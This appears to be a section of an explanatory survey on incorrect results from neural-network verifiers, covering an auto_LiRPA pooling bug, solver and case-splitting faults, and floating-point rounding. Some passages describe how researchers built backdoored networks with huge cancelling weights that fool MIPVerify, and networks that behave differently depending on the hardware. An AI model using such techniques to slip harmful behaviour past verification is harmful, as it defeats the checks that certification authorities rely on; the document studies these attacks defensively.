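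Even a large error in the bounds may produce no false proofs on difficult queries. Zhou and colleagues planted a bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that shrank the input region and the bounds on every layer by a chosen fraction. They ran both tools on four small networks with hidden counterexamples placed within 2% of the edge of the input region, so a shrinkage of 3% was enough to exclude them. But neither tool proved a false property until the shrinkage reached at least 26%, and on one network it took about 50%. The original bounds were probably so loose that the tools still couldn't finish a proof at smaller shrinkages. A real bug of this kind could go unnoticed for years and then start producing false proofs when someone improves another part of the verifier.

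### The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, two of the best-known verifiers, both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library for linear bound propagation. A bug in how auto_LiRPA bounded average pooling therefore affected both verifiers.

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values inside. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far the window moves each time. The two are often equal, so the windows sit side by side. auto_LiRPA treated them as always equal. When they differed, it computed unsound bounds without giving an error or warning.

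In average pooling on a row of six values, with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, the first window covers values 1 to 3 and the second covers values 3 to 5. If a verifier uses a stride of 3 by mistake, its second window covers values 4 to 6 instead. Both strides give two outputs, so the next layer fits either way. If the third value can range from 0 to 3 and the others are fixed at 0, the correct second average can reach 1. The verifier would calculate it as always 0 and wrongly prove that it stays at or below 0.5.

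Zhou and colleagues found the library bug while testing verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. For one pooling network, they had nine false properties. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported all nine as proved when they split on neurons. When they split on inputs, α,β-CROWN reported six as proved and NeuralSAT reported three. The number of false proofs caused by the same bug therefore depended on how the verifier searched.

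The bug also made the tools look better than they were. The pooling networks had another 40 properties without planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each claimed to prove 70% to 75% of them, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. Without the known counterexamples to other properties, the two faulty tools would have seemed clearly better. Zhou and colleagues mark those results as likely unsound, though some of the properties may well be true.

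The auto_LiRPA developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the corrected library. Three members of Zhou's team had helped write the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, so they had an unusually direct connection to the people who could fix the bug. Because both verifiers' errors came from the same library, their agreement was very weak evidence that their answers were correct.

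### Calling an outside solver

Many verifiers use a general-purpose optimiser for part of their work. The most common is Gurobi, which is commercial. In 2026, it was a listed requirement for at least some of the work done by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and vibecheck. nnenum uses the free optimiser GLPK for linear programs, and n2v uses HiGHS, which is also free.

A verifier that uses an optimiser can produce wrong answers even if the optimiser works as documented. The verifier has to translate its constraints into the optimiser's format and interpret the result correctly. Gurobi, for example, has a status code that means a problem is either infeasible or unbounded. A verifier that treats this code as "infeasible" would sometimes report a proof where there is none. The same would happen if it took "no solution found before the time limit" to mean "no solution exists".

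Stopping conditions can also cause problems, as when Bunel and colleagues let the optimiser stop at an output of exactly zero. The optimisers also use floating-point arithmetic, which is why *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls their use in the early verifiers Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock unsound.

In the most serious known case, the version of Marabou from the 2023 competition reported that it had proved every property in that year's vision-transformer benchmark, but this result was unsound. Zhou and colleagues later tested the same version on networks with hidden counterexamples. It reported 19 of 20 false properties of two small vision transformers as proved, and all ten false properties of a network that uses the tanh activation function.

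Marabou's developers suspected a bug in how their tool interacts with Gurobi's engine for quadratic programs, which contain products of variables. That explanation is plausible for transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values by one another, but it's less clear why the bug would affect a tanh network, which contains no such products. Nobody has published the actual cause.

The 2024 version of Marabou returned no false UNSATs on the tanh networks. It doesn't support the transformers, so the tests could not show whether the fault remained there. Like the tools with the pooling bug, the 2023 version had a misleading advantage over other tools. It claimed to prove all 20 ordinary properties of the transformers and half of the ordinary properties of the tanh networks, while no other tool that could run these networks proved any.

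### Splitting into cases

A verifier that splits a query into cases must resolve all of them. If it skips one, it may return UNSAT without checking the inputs that violate the property.

A verifier checking that y₁ stays at or below 5 in the earlier small network might split the range of x₂ at 0. Where x₂ is at least 0, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of exactly 5 on y₁, which proves the requirement there. The counterexample (1, −1) lies in the other half. A verifier that skipped that half, or marked it as finished after a timeout, would wrongly report the requirement as proved.

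A verifier combines the results of the cases by the same rule it uses for alternatives joined by "or", so the bug that Troxell and colleagues found shows how this code can fail. The best evidence about splitting itself comes from another planted bug. Zhou and colleagues altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to discard a random share of the new cases after each round of splitting. On the same four networks, neither tool reported a false property as proved when the share was below 38%. At 46%, both reported every false property as proved.

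The change is probably so sudden because the losses compound with each round of splitting. If each split turns one case into two and the verifier then loses a share β of them, each round multiplies the number of open cases by about 2(1 − β). As long as β is below 50%, this factor is greater than 1, and the list of open cases grows until time runs out. Above 50%, the list shrinks until it is empty, and the verifier reports UNSAT. The bounds also settle some cases correctly, which would explain why the observed thresholds are a little below 50%.

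A verifier that occasionally loses a case is more dangerous on easy queries, because after a single split, one lost case can determine whether the answer is SAT or UNSAT. The same verifier will mostly time out on hard queries.

### Writing the counterexample

When the search finds a counterexample, the verifier still has to convert its internal values into an input for the original network. This can take several steps. Agate, for instance, merges the network and the property into a single model, so it has to convert what it finds there into a valid input for the original network. Its serious bug in 2026 was in the code that processes counterexamples after the search.

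The competition's counterexample files are also supposed to list the network's outputs. In 2026 some tools left these out, and others listed values that differed from what the organisers computed. The rules were unclear about how to handle this. The organisers decided to ignore the listed outputs and judge the outputs they got by running the network on each input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files.

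A fault at this stage affects only SAT answers, and a verifier can usually catch it by running the network on the counterexample before answering. This check can also reveal a mistake in the importer if the counterexample works inside the verifier but fails in ONNX Runtime.

### Which methods depend on which stages

Every verifier has to read the property and import the network, so faults in these steps can cause wrong answers in all four families of methods. A tool from any family can also write counterexamples incorrectly, if it returns them. The other stages matter more to some families than to others.

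| Family | Wrong bounds | Faulty outside solver | Lost cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | Can fix a neuron in the wrong state | A risk where the tool uses one for linear constraints | A direct risk |
| MILP | Can exclude real inputs from the problem | The whole answer depends on it | A risk inside the optimiser |
| Reachability with star sets | Can skip a split that was needed | A risk when computing the range of a set | A direct risk in the exact version |
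| Abstract interpretation | The bounds are the proof | No risk in a single pass | No risk in a single pass |

Wrong bounds can cause wrong answers even in MILP, which is supposed to be exact, because its encoding of a ReLU uses the lower and upper input bounds, l and u, as constants. If an earlier step wrongly computes u = 2 for the example ReLU on [−1, 3], the constraint y ≤ u·a caps the output at 2. Since y must also be at least x, the encoding excludes every network input that makes x greater than 2. The optimiser then correctly finds no solution with an output above 2.5, and the verifier reports a false proof.

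Verifiers that use exact star sets have a similar weakness. If the range computed for a neuron's input is wrongly all negative, the verifier sets the neuron's output to zero and never splits the star to consider the active case. An SMT solver that computes bounds to avoid unnecessary splits can make the same mistake.

Most leading tools combine several families, so they can fail in any of the ways those families can. For example, α,β-CROWN can make errors in its bounds, its splitting, or the outside solver it uses on some networks. But combining more methods doesn't necessarily lead to more errors. Vibecheck combines almost every method in the table and had a clean record in 2026.

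SuperSimple has far fewer parts. It searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds with auto_LiRPA, without splitting or calling an optimiser, yet it still had incorrect results in 2026. Splitting and the optimiser can't have caused them, but the published results don't show whether its bounds or its counterexamples were wrong.

Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, report five other bugs but do not say which part of each verifier failed. They count crashes as well as wrong answers as bugs. Two of the five were in Marabou, two in ERAN, which uses abstract interpretation, and one in Neurify, which refines interval bounds. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one. The remaining three were still unconfirmed when the paper appeared.

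## When does floating-point arithmetic make a verifier wrong?

A verifier can return a wrong answer even if every formula in its code is correct for real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and they round the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that this rounding happens both in the verifier while it computes its bounds and in the network when it runs. Rounding in either place can make a proof false.

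### One sum with two answers

Most networks run in single precision, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. The number 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2²⁴. The 1 disappears, so

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

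If the computer subtracts first, the 1 survives:

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Suppose a network's output neuron receives 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ from the previous layer, has a bias of 1, and must output at least 0.5. A program that adds the bias last outputs 1, which meets the requirement, but one that adds the bias to the first value outputs 0, which violates it. Both programs may be running the same ONNX file, because the format does not necessarily fix the order of the additions.

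Trained networks rarely contain numbers like these, but milder cases occur in ordinary components. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function with the formula x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. That property is false in single precision, where x = 15 gives 0.9375 but x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

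### What a proof can be about

A proof might concern the network over the real numbers, the network as one particular program computes it, or the network on whatever hardware someone later uses. The example neuron gives different answers for these:

| What the proof is about | Output | Is it at least 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| The network over the real numbers | 1 | Yes |
| A program that adds the bias last | 1 | Yes |
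| A program that adds the bias second | 0 | No |
| Any program on any hardware | 0 or 1 | Not always |

Most verifiers try to verify the network as if it computed with real numbers. According to Manino and colleagues, the competition's tools are supposed to do so too, although the competition allows a small tolerance when it checks counterexamples. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, argue that it is better to verify the network as people run it, in floating-point arithmetic and with the additions in any order. They also note that many complete verifiers fall short even on the easier task of verifying the real-number network, because they use floating-point numbers internally with no firm limit on the error.

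### Images on the edge of a proof

Rounding had already caused occasional wrong answers, such as Reluplex's three false proofs on the collision queries. Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to search for such failures systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. Their main target was MIPVerify, the complete verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on their MILP encoding.

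They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They ran each with five different ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics cards. For each dataset they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust, and attacked each one in three steps:

1. They dimmed the image until the proof only just held. Reducing the brightness factor by less than another 10⁻⁷ would have made MIPVerify report a violation.
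2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed input on which the correct class had the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, and kept the changes that reduced the lead, until the running network chose another class.

The last step works because rounding makes the output fluctuate. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel's value by up to a millionth, the output changed irregularly, even though no ReLU switched between active and inactive.

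The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. It succeeded most often against Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors (32 of 64), and least often against matrix multiplication on a graphics card (8 of 64). In 18 of the 82 cases the random changes weren't needed, because the input from the second step already fooled the running network.

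These figures are weak evidence of how often MIPVerify errs on ordinary images, because the attack adjusted every image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it. They also don't show whether MIPVerify was wrong about the real-number network, since Jia and Rinard tested its results only against running code.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bound propagation, was less vulnerable to small rounding errors because its bounds were loose. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones, which were too close to the boundary between robust and non-robust for its bounds to settle.

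That protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard chose the network themselves. They built one with two output scores. The first comes from a ReLU whose bias keeps it barely inactive on every allowed input, so in exact arithmetic it should be 0. The second is always 10⁻⁷, so the second class should always win. CROWN proved this, but PyTorch rounds after each layer, and on some inputs the rounding errors pushed the first score above 10⁻⁷. The attack worked on all five implementations. An extra layer that multiplies the scores by 10⁷ would make them look like ordinary classification scores and hide how small the original difference was.

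### A solver that loses the 1

CROWN's proof was correct by design for the real-number version of the network. Zombori and colleagues produced a worse failure, in which MIPVerify was wrong about both the real-number version of a network and the version that runs in floating-point arithmetic.

Their simplest network takes one number x between 0 and 1. Its key neuron computes

C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1)

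where ω is a huge weight and B comes from an earlier neuron. B equals 1 as long as x is at most 0.5, and then falls. C is therefore 1 on the lower half of the range and 0 on almost all of the upper half. The network chooses the first class when C is 1 and the second when C is 0.

MIPVerify had to determine whether every x in the range gets the same class as x = 0.75. It should have answered SAT, because half of the range gets the other class. But the solvers work in double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits. If ω is more than 2⁵³ and the solver adds 1 to it before cancelling the two large terms, rounding can remove the 1. C then seems to be 0 everywhere.

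The team tried 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, with 500 values of another parameter that controls how fast B falls. Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all returned a false UNSAT for every combination. When the network runs, it adds the bias last, so it keeps the 1 and has the violations that MIPVerify missed.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ would make a reviewer suspicious, so the team replaced it with a product of much smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 extra layers. MIPVerify still failed on every such network with ω above 2⁵⁴, and on more than 90% of those with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

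They then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network reports the next digit up, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the verification allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Every image therefore has a counterexample within the allowed region, and the verifier should have reported that 100% of the images were vulnerable. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

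The team also ran the backdoored network through three other verifiers without tuning them, and calls the results preliminary. Neurify declared it safe on all 1,000 images tested, though some of its bounds were infinite, which suggests that a coding fault may have contributed. nnenum returned a false UNSAT for 180 of 980 images and "unknown" for the rest. RefinePoly, which combines ERAN's DeepPoly analysis with MILP, returned 33 false UNSATs on 980 images. DeepPoly's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding, so the MILP part is a plausible source of the errors, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

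This particular attack is easy to defend against. Changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion does not change a normal network's accuracy, but it stops the two huge weights from cancelling. About half the time, this switches the backdoor off permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but MIPVerify then found it on 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

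### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Most networks don't come from attackers, so it is useful to know how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network. Murray's evidence is the clearest because he tested a verifier that does not round.

The verifier uses Lipschitz certification. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast one class's lead over another can change as the input moves. If the winning class leads by more than L·ε at an input x, it also wins at every input within distance ε of x. Tobler and colleagues had written a verifier of this kind that calculates in exact fractions, and had proved it correct with a proof checker. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding when the network itself ran.

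Murray first tested whether false certificates exist, and found 30 for each of three image classifiers. In single precision, their distances ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.141 to 0.3 at which people normally certify these networks. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, which is much closer to the normal range.

He then searched at the normal distances, using real test images and allowing only pixel values that an 8-bit image file can store. He found no false certificates. Such a search can miss some, but there is a convincing explanation for why he found none. Most images passed the check by a margin far larger than the rounding errors.

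Murray reversed this result by changing only the weights, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the certifier's calculation stays the same. In single precision, rounding loses digits of the small values when they are added to the large ones, just as 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those certificates were demonstrably false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers gave 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the images certified.

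Manino and colleagues translated some of the competition's networks into C. Competition tools had found counterexamples to 208 of the properties, but for two of these (about 1%), none of the known counterexamples worked in the C version. This figure covers only SAT answers, and the counterexamples may have been slightly invalid to begin with.

Rounding is unlikely to invalidate a proof about an ordinary single-precision network unless the property holds by only a tiny margin. It becomes a serious problem when the network runs in a less precise format or when the person who supplied the weights wants the verifier to fail.

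### Why correct bounds may not be enough

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by using interval analysis with outward rounding. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues argue that this gives only what they call theoretical soundness, meaning that the bounds contain the output of the real-number network. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain whatever the deployed network outputs, including on hardware where the order of operations can vary from run to run.

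For the example neuron, a verifier can be right about the exact output but wrong about the program's output. A verifier that cancels the large numbers first gets the interval [1, 1]. This is correct for the exact output, which is 1, and proves that it is at least 0.5. But a program that adds the bias second outputs 0, which is outside the interval. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't help, because a double-precision verifier gets [1, 1] in either order and the single-precision program still outputs 0.

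If the verifier copied the program's order and precision exactly, it would first get [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains the program's output. But the verifier has to know the order, and Zombori and colleagues point out that when hardware splits a sum into parallel parts, the number of possible groupings can grow exponentially. Szász and colleagues likewise argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

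Szász and colleagues supported the argument with an attack triggered by the machine a network runs on instead of by its input. The example neuron could serve as a simple detector, since it outputs 1 on some machines and 0 on others. An attacker could connect it to a switch that makes the network behave well in one environment and badly in another. They built networks that detect the order or the precision of floating-point operations, and tested several well-known verifiers on them, all of which were vulnerable.

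A verifier can fail this test even if its bounds on the real-number network are correct, because the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic and computes different values.

### Verifying the program itself

One way to close the gap is to verify the code that will run. General-purpose software verifiers can model every bit of each number in a C program. To test whether they can handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues assembled NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program has a property to check, and roughly half of the properties are false.

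The team knew most of the answers without relying on a verifier. For functions of one variable, they could try every 32-bit input, and they built other programs so that the answer followed from the construction. The exceptions were 125 supposedly true properties from the competition, for which they had to rely on the results of real-number verifiers.

They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program:

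| Tool | Correct | False UNSAT | False SAT | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 25% |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 42% |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 17% |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 25% |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 1,018 definite verdicts in Manino and colleagues' results, 225 (22%) were wrong. They report that 3% of the results were incorrect, a figure that counts every run, including the majority that ended without a verdict.

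Rounding does not seem to explain most of these errors. CBMC's main problem was that it often treated the results of mathematical functions such as the exponential as arbitrary numbers, so it found "violations" that could never happen. When the team supplied the source code of these functions from a standard library, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But PeSCo's false UNSATs rose from 10 to 27, and it also returned 18 false SATs. CBMC also returned spurious counterexamples for some plain ReLU networks, which don't use these functions.

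ESBMC's clean record is recent. The team, all of whom work on ESBMC, ran its older versions on the same programs. The 2022 version returned 234 false UNSATs and the 2023 version 210, because of a faulty implementation of k-induction, a general proof technique for loops that is unrelated to rounding. Nobody noticed the fault until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version returned ten false UNSATs and the 2026 version none, but the 2026 version also solved fewer programs correctly (114, down from 231).

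Software verifiers also struggle with larger networks. On the 331 programs that came from competition networks, which have only a few hundred neurons, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Software verifiers currently have a more useful goal than most network verifiers, but they achieve it far less often, and several of them make more mistakes.

### What sound arithmetic costs

Outward rounding is the remedy that takes the least computation, since it changes only the last digit of each bound. It protects a proof about the real-number network if the verifier applies it at every step. Murray names PyRAT as a verifier that keeps its own calculations sound with rounded intervals. Zombori and colleagues found that ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, widens its intervals by a fixed constant and doesn't handle the coefficients of its linear bounds safely. ReluVal did catch their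 simple adversarial network, but they think someone could design another network to fool it.

Rounding is harder to account for in MILP verifiers because it happens inside a third-party solver. An exact solver that works with fractions would avoid it, but Jia and Rinard doubt that such a solver could handle the amount of arithmetic in a neural network. The verifier would also have to compute the constants in its encoding exactly, and the answer would still apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. They consider a solver with directed rounding more realistic. FMIPVerify uses MILP and accounts for the network's floating-point execution, but its developers evaluated it on small problems, with images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

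To cover the running network as well, a verifier has to allow for the rounding in each of the network's operations. There is a standard limit on this error for a sum of n products. In single precision, with u = 2⁻²⁴, and leaving aside a minute term for numbers close to zero, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

The limit holds for any order of addition. For the example neuron, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the output could be off by up to about 6. The verifier can therefore prove only that the output lies between roughly −5 and 7. This range is too wide to prove that the output is at least 0.5. The proof should fail, because some programs output 0.

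Murray's own certifier is based on this limit. It works through the network layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it inherits, by an amount that depends on its weights, and adds some new rounding error of its own. At the output, the certifier approves an input only if

lead − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every competing class. The lead is the one that the running network reports at the original input. E₁ covers the rounding error in that reported lead, and E₂ covers the error at any other input within distance ε. The certifier needs both because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-number network, so the argument has to cross from floating-point to exact arithmetic at one input and back again at the other.

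Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, including those for the altered networks. The table below shows how much this strictness reduces the share of images certified, compared with GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly in ERAN that runs on graphics cards. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies in single precision. EMNIST is a larger collection of handwritten characters. "With measurements" means that Murray's certifier ran the network in double precision to measure some of the quantities for which it would otherwise have had to assume the worst case.

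| Test set | Murray, real numbers | Murray, floating point | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

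GPUPoly loses almost all its certificates on four of the five test sets, partly because it also does its own analysis in single precision. Murray tried a more lenient setup that did the analysis in double precision and counted only part of the network's rounding, and GPUPoly still lost most of its certificates on three of the five. The comparison between the tools isn't exact, because they measure distance differently and GPUPoly had the easier region to certify.

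Murray's certifier loses little except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the distance being certified. The allowance for rounding is therefore as large as the allowance for the change in the input. The certifier is fast enough, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Neither tool could certify any image in half precision.

The guarantee from Murray's certifier applies only to fully connected ReLU networks, and its main theorem assumes standard rounding. The machine-learning library TensorFlow breaks that assumption in single precision by turning extremely small numbers into zero, so Murray had to run the networks another way. He gives an extension for this behaviour, but he has machine-checked only the main theory. The certifier is a Python program without a correctness proof.

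Another approach is to change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's values to multiples of one number and its weights to multiples of another. Every exact product, and every sum of these products, is then a multiple of some step size s. If the rounding error is always less than s/2, the program can round each result to the nearest multiple of s and recover the exact answer. Every machine then computes the same outputs for the same inputs. However, researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

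Jia and Rinard reject the simpler approach of proving robustness at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is big enough. Murray's results suggest that a margin would usually work for networks from a trusted source, but his altered networks show that the verifier can't detect through real-number reasoning when it has failed.

### Is it a bug?

Suppose a verifier proves a property of the real-number network, and the deployed network then violates it. The verifier's developers can reasonably say that their tool worked correctly, because it proved the property for the real-number network, which is all the competition requires. The network file does not specify the order of the additions, so they had no single program to check. To fix the problem, they would have to develop a different method, which might prove far fewer properties.

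An engineer who relies on a proof about an aircraft's neural network needs it to hold on the actual computer, which uses floating-point rather than real-number arithmetic. Jia and Rinard say that a verifier that ignores floating-point arithmetic offers no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or weights. Zombori and colleagues are particularly concerned about certification authorities, because an attacker could submit a network that passes verification but contains a backdoor.

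The developers have the stronger argument that floating-point discrepancies are not bugs, as long as they state clearly that the proof is about real numbers. That argument does not apply to MIPVerify's failure on the networks with huge weights, because those answers were wrong for the real-number network too. It also would not apply to a tool that is described as sound for floating-point arithmetic but returns a false UNSAT on hardware it is supposed to cover. Jia and Rinard recommend that even verifiers with sound rounding state which implementations of the network their results apply to.

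When a counterexample turns up after a verifier has answered UNSAT, a developer can often check whether it comes only from floating-point rounding by running the network on that input in exact arithmetic. This is possible because the weights and inputs are floating-point numbers, which are also exact fractions, and a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and compares. The computation is slow but usually feasible. If the output still violates the property, the UNSAT answer was false and the verifier has a bug under any definition. If the violation disappears, the input doesn't contradict the verifier's claim about real numbers, but the network still isn't safe to run on the machine that produced the violation.

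## Why are bugs so common in these tools?

Elsaleh and Katz attribute the bugs mostly to verifiers having become so complex that mistakes are easy to make. Verifiers also do delicate arithmetic, which is another source of errors, and their developers keep adding experimental features, which can bring new bugs. Elsaleh and Katz point out that many verifiers now exist, but this mainly explains why people notice bugs, since anyone can compare two tools' answers.

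Most of the evidence that bugs are common comes from competitions and deliberate tests. These count wrong answers to particular queries, so they are a poor guide to how many separate bugs a typical verifier contains.

### Complexity, arithmetic and new features

When people have traced a wrong answer to a specific piece of logic in the code, the mistake has often been quite simple. One verifier kept only the result for the last alternative in an "or". auto_LiRPA treated every pooling window as if it moved by its own width. Agate found real violations but corrupted the counterexamples while converting them. None of these mistakes involved hard mathematics. Intricate algorithms still contribute to bugs because they need a lot of ordinary code around them. Mistakes in the algorithms themselves may also be harder to trace, and if so, they are under-represented among the known faults.

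Rounding errors caused Reluplex's false proofs on the collision queries and MIPVerify's failures on networks with huge weights. But they rarely invalidate a proof about an ordinary single-precision network, so they probably explain only a small share of the wrong answers in the competition.

The evidence that new features cause bugs is mixed. The software verifier ESBMC gave no wrong answers one year, some the next and none the year after, so errors can come and go as developers change a tool. The evidence from nnenum is less convincing. Its team reported, in a note reprinted by Ladner and colleagues, that in 2026 they reworked convolutional layers and added some support for residual connections, which let values skip layers. But the new code probably wasn't the cause of nnenum's errors, because 54 of its 58 incorrect results were on SafeNLP, where the network has two fully connected layers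 and neither of those features.

Two teams said in 2026 that their tools, Agate and Bright, were unfinished. Agate had the most incorrect results of any tool, while Bright had none. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, so its developers had much less code to get right.

Developers also keep writing new tools from scratch. The competition had 12 tools in 2021, eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and 13 in 2026. The 2024 figure comes from Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*.

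### Too much to support, too few people

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, uses networks with five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. A tool that enters every benchmark today must also handle an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,000 inputs. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 553 networks in total. These networks use ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, sine, cosine, sign, max pooling and other operations. A verifier has to import and bound each operation correctly, and a tool that combines several methods may need a different bounding rule for each method.

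Developers have little time to prepare their tools for the competition. In 2026, people proposed and discussed benchmarks from April to June, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July. VNN-LIB 2.0 came out the same year, and four benchmarks in the competition's second track were available only in that format. Agate's developer blames its main bug on a last-minute change.

The teams are also small. Seven of the 13 entries list only one or two people, though α,β-CROWN's lists nine and PyRAT's lists five. Almost all the developers work at universities. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) observes that academic developers of formal analysis tools don't always prioritize robustness. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) adds that academic computer science gives too little credit for building tools, so a researcher who spends months on a parser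 or a test suite may be taking a career risk.

Tuning makes testing even harder. Developers supply the settings for their tools in competitions, and some teams choose different settings for each benchmark. NNV's team, for example, picks the first analysis method based on the size of the network and its input. Each setting can change which code handles a query. Ten independent on/off options give 1,024 combinations, far more than a small team is likely to test thoroughly. The faulty "or" appeared only when an optional pass was on, so developers who normally left it off could easily have missed the bug.

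But a tool that needs no tuning can still give incorrect results. NeuralSAT had 94, although its developers say it runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks without any tuning.

### Why faster code is riskier

A verifier gets no credit for a proof it finishes after the time limit. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds per SafeNLP query and 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query. Developers therefore try to make their tools avoid repeating work, do many calculations at once, and stop early.

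A verifier can avoid repeating work by reusing bounds. If it splits a case in two, the bounds for the original case still hold for both halves, because each half contains only some of the original inputs. But bounds for one half may not hold for the other. In the small network from earlier, y₁ is at most 5 when x₂ is at least 0, but it reaches 6 at (1, −1), which is in the other half. A verifier that reused the bound of 5 there would wrongly conclude that y₁ never exceeds 5.

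A verifier can use a graphics processor to bound thousands of cases at once, but it then has to keep track of which result belongs to which case. A slower program that handles one case at a time doesn't have this problem. Suppose a batch contains four cases and the verifier proves the first and third, so it should continue with the second and fourth. If it removes the finished cases from its list of case numbers but not from its list of input regions, the two remaining cases will be matched to the first two regions. The verifier will never check the fourth region, and it may return UNSAT even if that region contains a counterexample.

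Stopping early is a shortcut that has caused errors. For example, Bunel and colleagues got invalid counterexamples when they let the optimiser stop at an output of zero. The faulty "or" was also in a shortcut.

Making a verifier faster can also make its rounding less careful. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but they mention graphics processors only separately, as a way to handle large networks. The guarantee is therefore weaker on graphics processors, though no failure is known. The developers entered PyRAT in the 2026 competition on a machine with a graphics card, and it had no incorrect results.

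An improvement can even expose an old bug in code that nobody has touched, as the bugs that Zhou and colleagues planted suggest.

### Missing definitions

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) offers a different explanation, arguing that researchers have focused on efficient algorithms and treated programming-language questions as secondary. As a result, developers often have no exact definition of what their verifier should check.

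One problem is that the verifier checks an exported copy of the network. A team trains the network in one program and exports it to ONNX, and if the export changes the network's behaviour, the proof may not apply to the original. If the ONNX description of an operation is vague, the developer of an importer also has to guess how the operation should behave. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked in September 2024, the official description of convolution was a single sentence saying, in effect, that it takes an input and a filter and computes an output. For details of some operations, the documentation referred readers to other software, such as PyTorch and NumPy.

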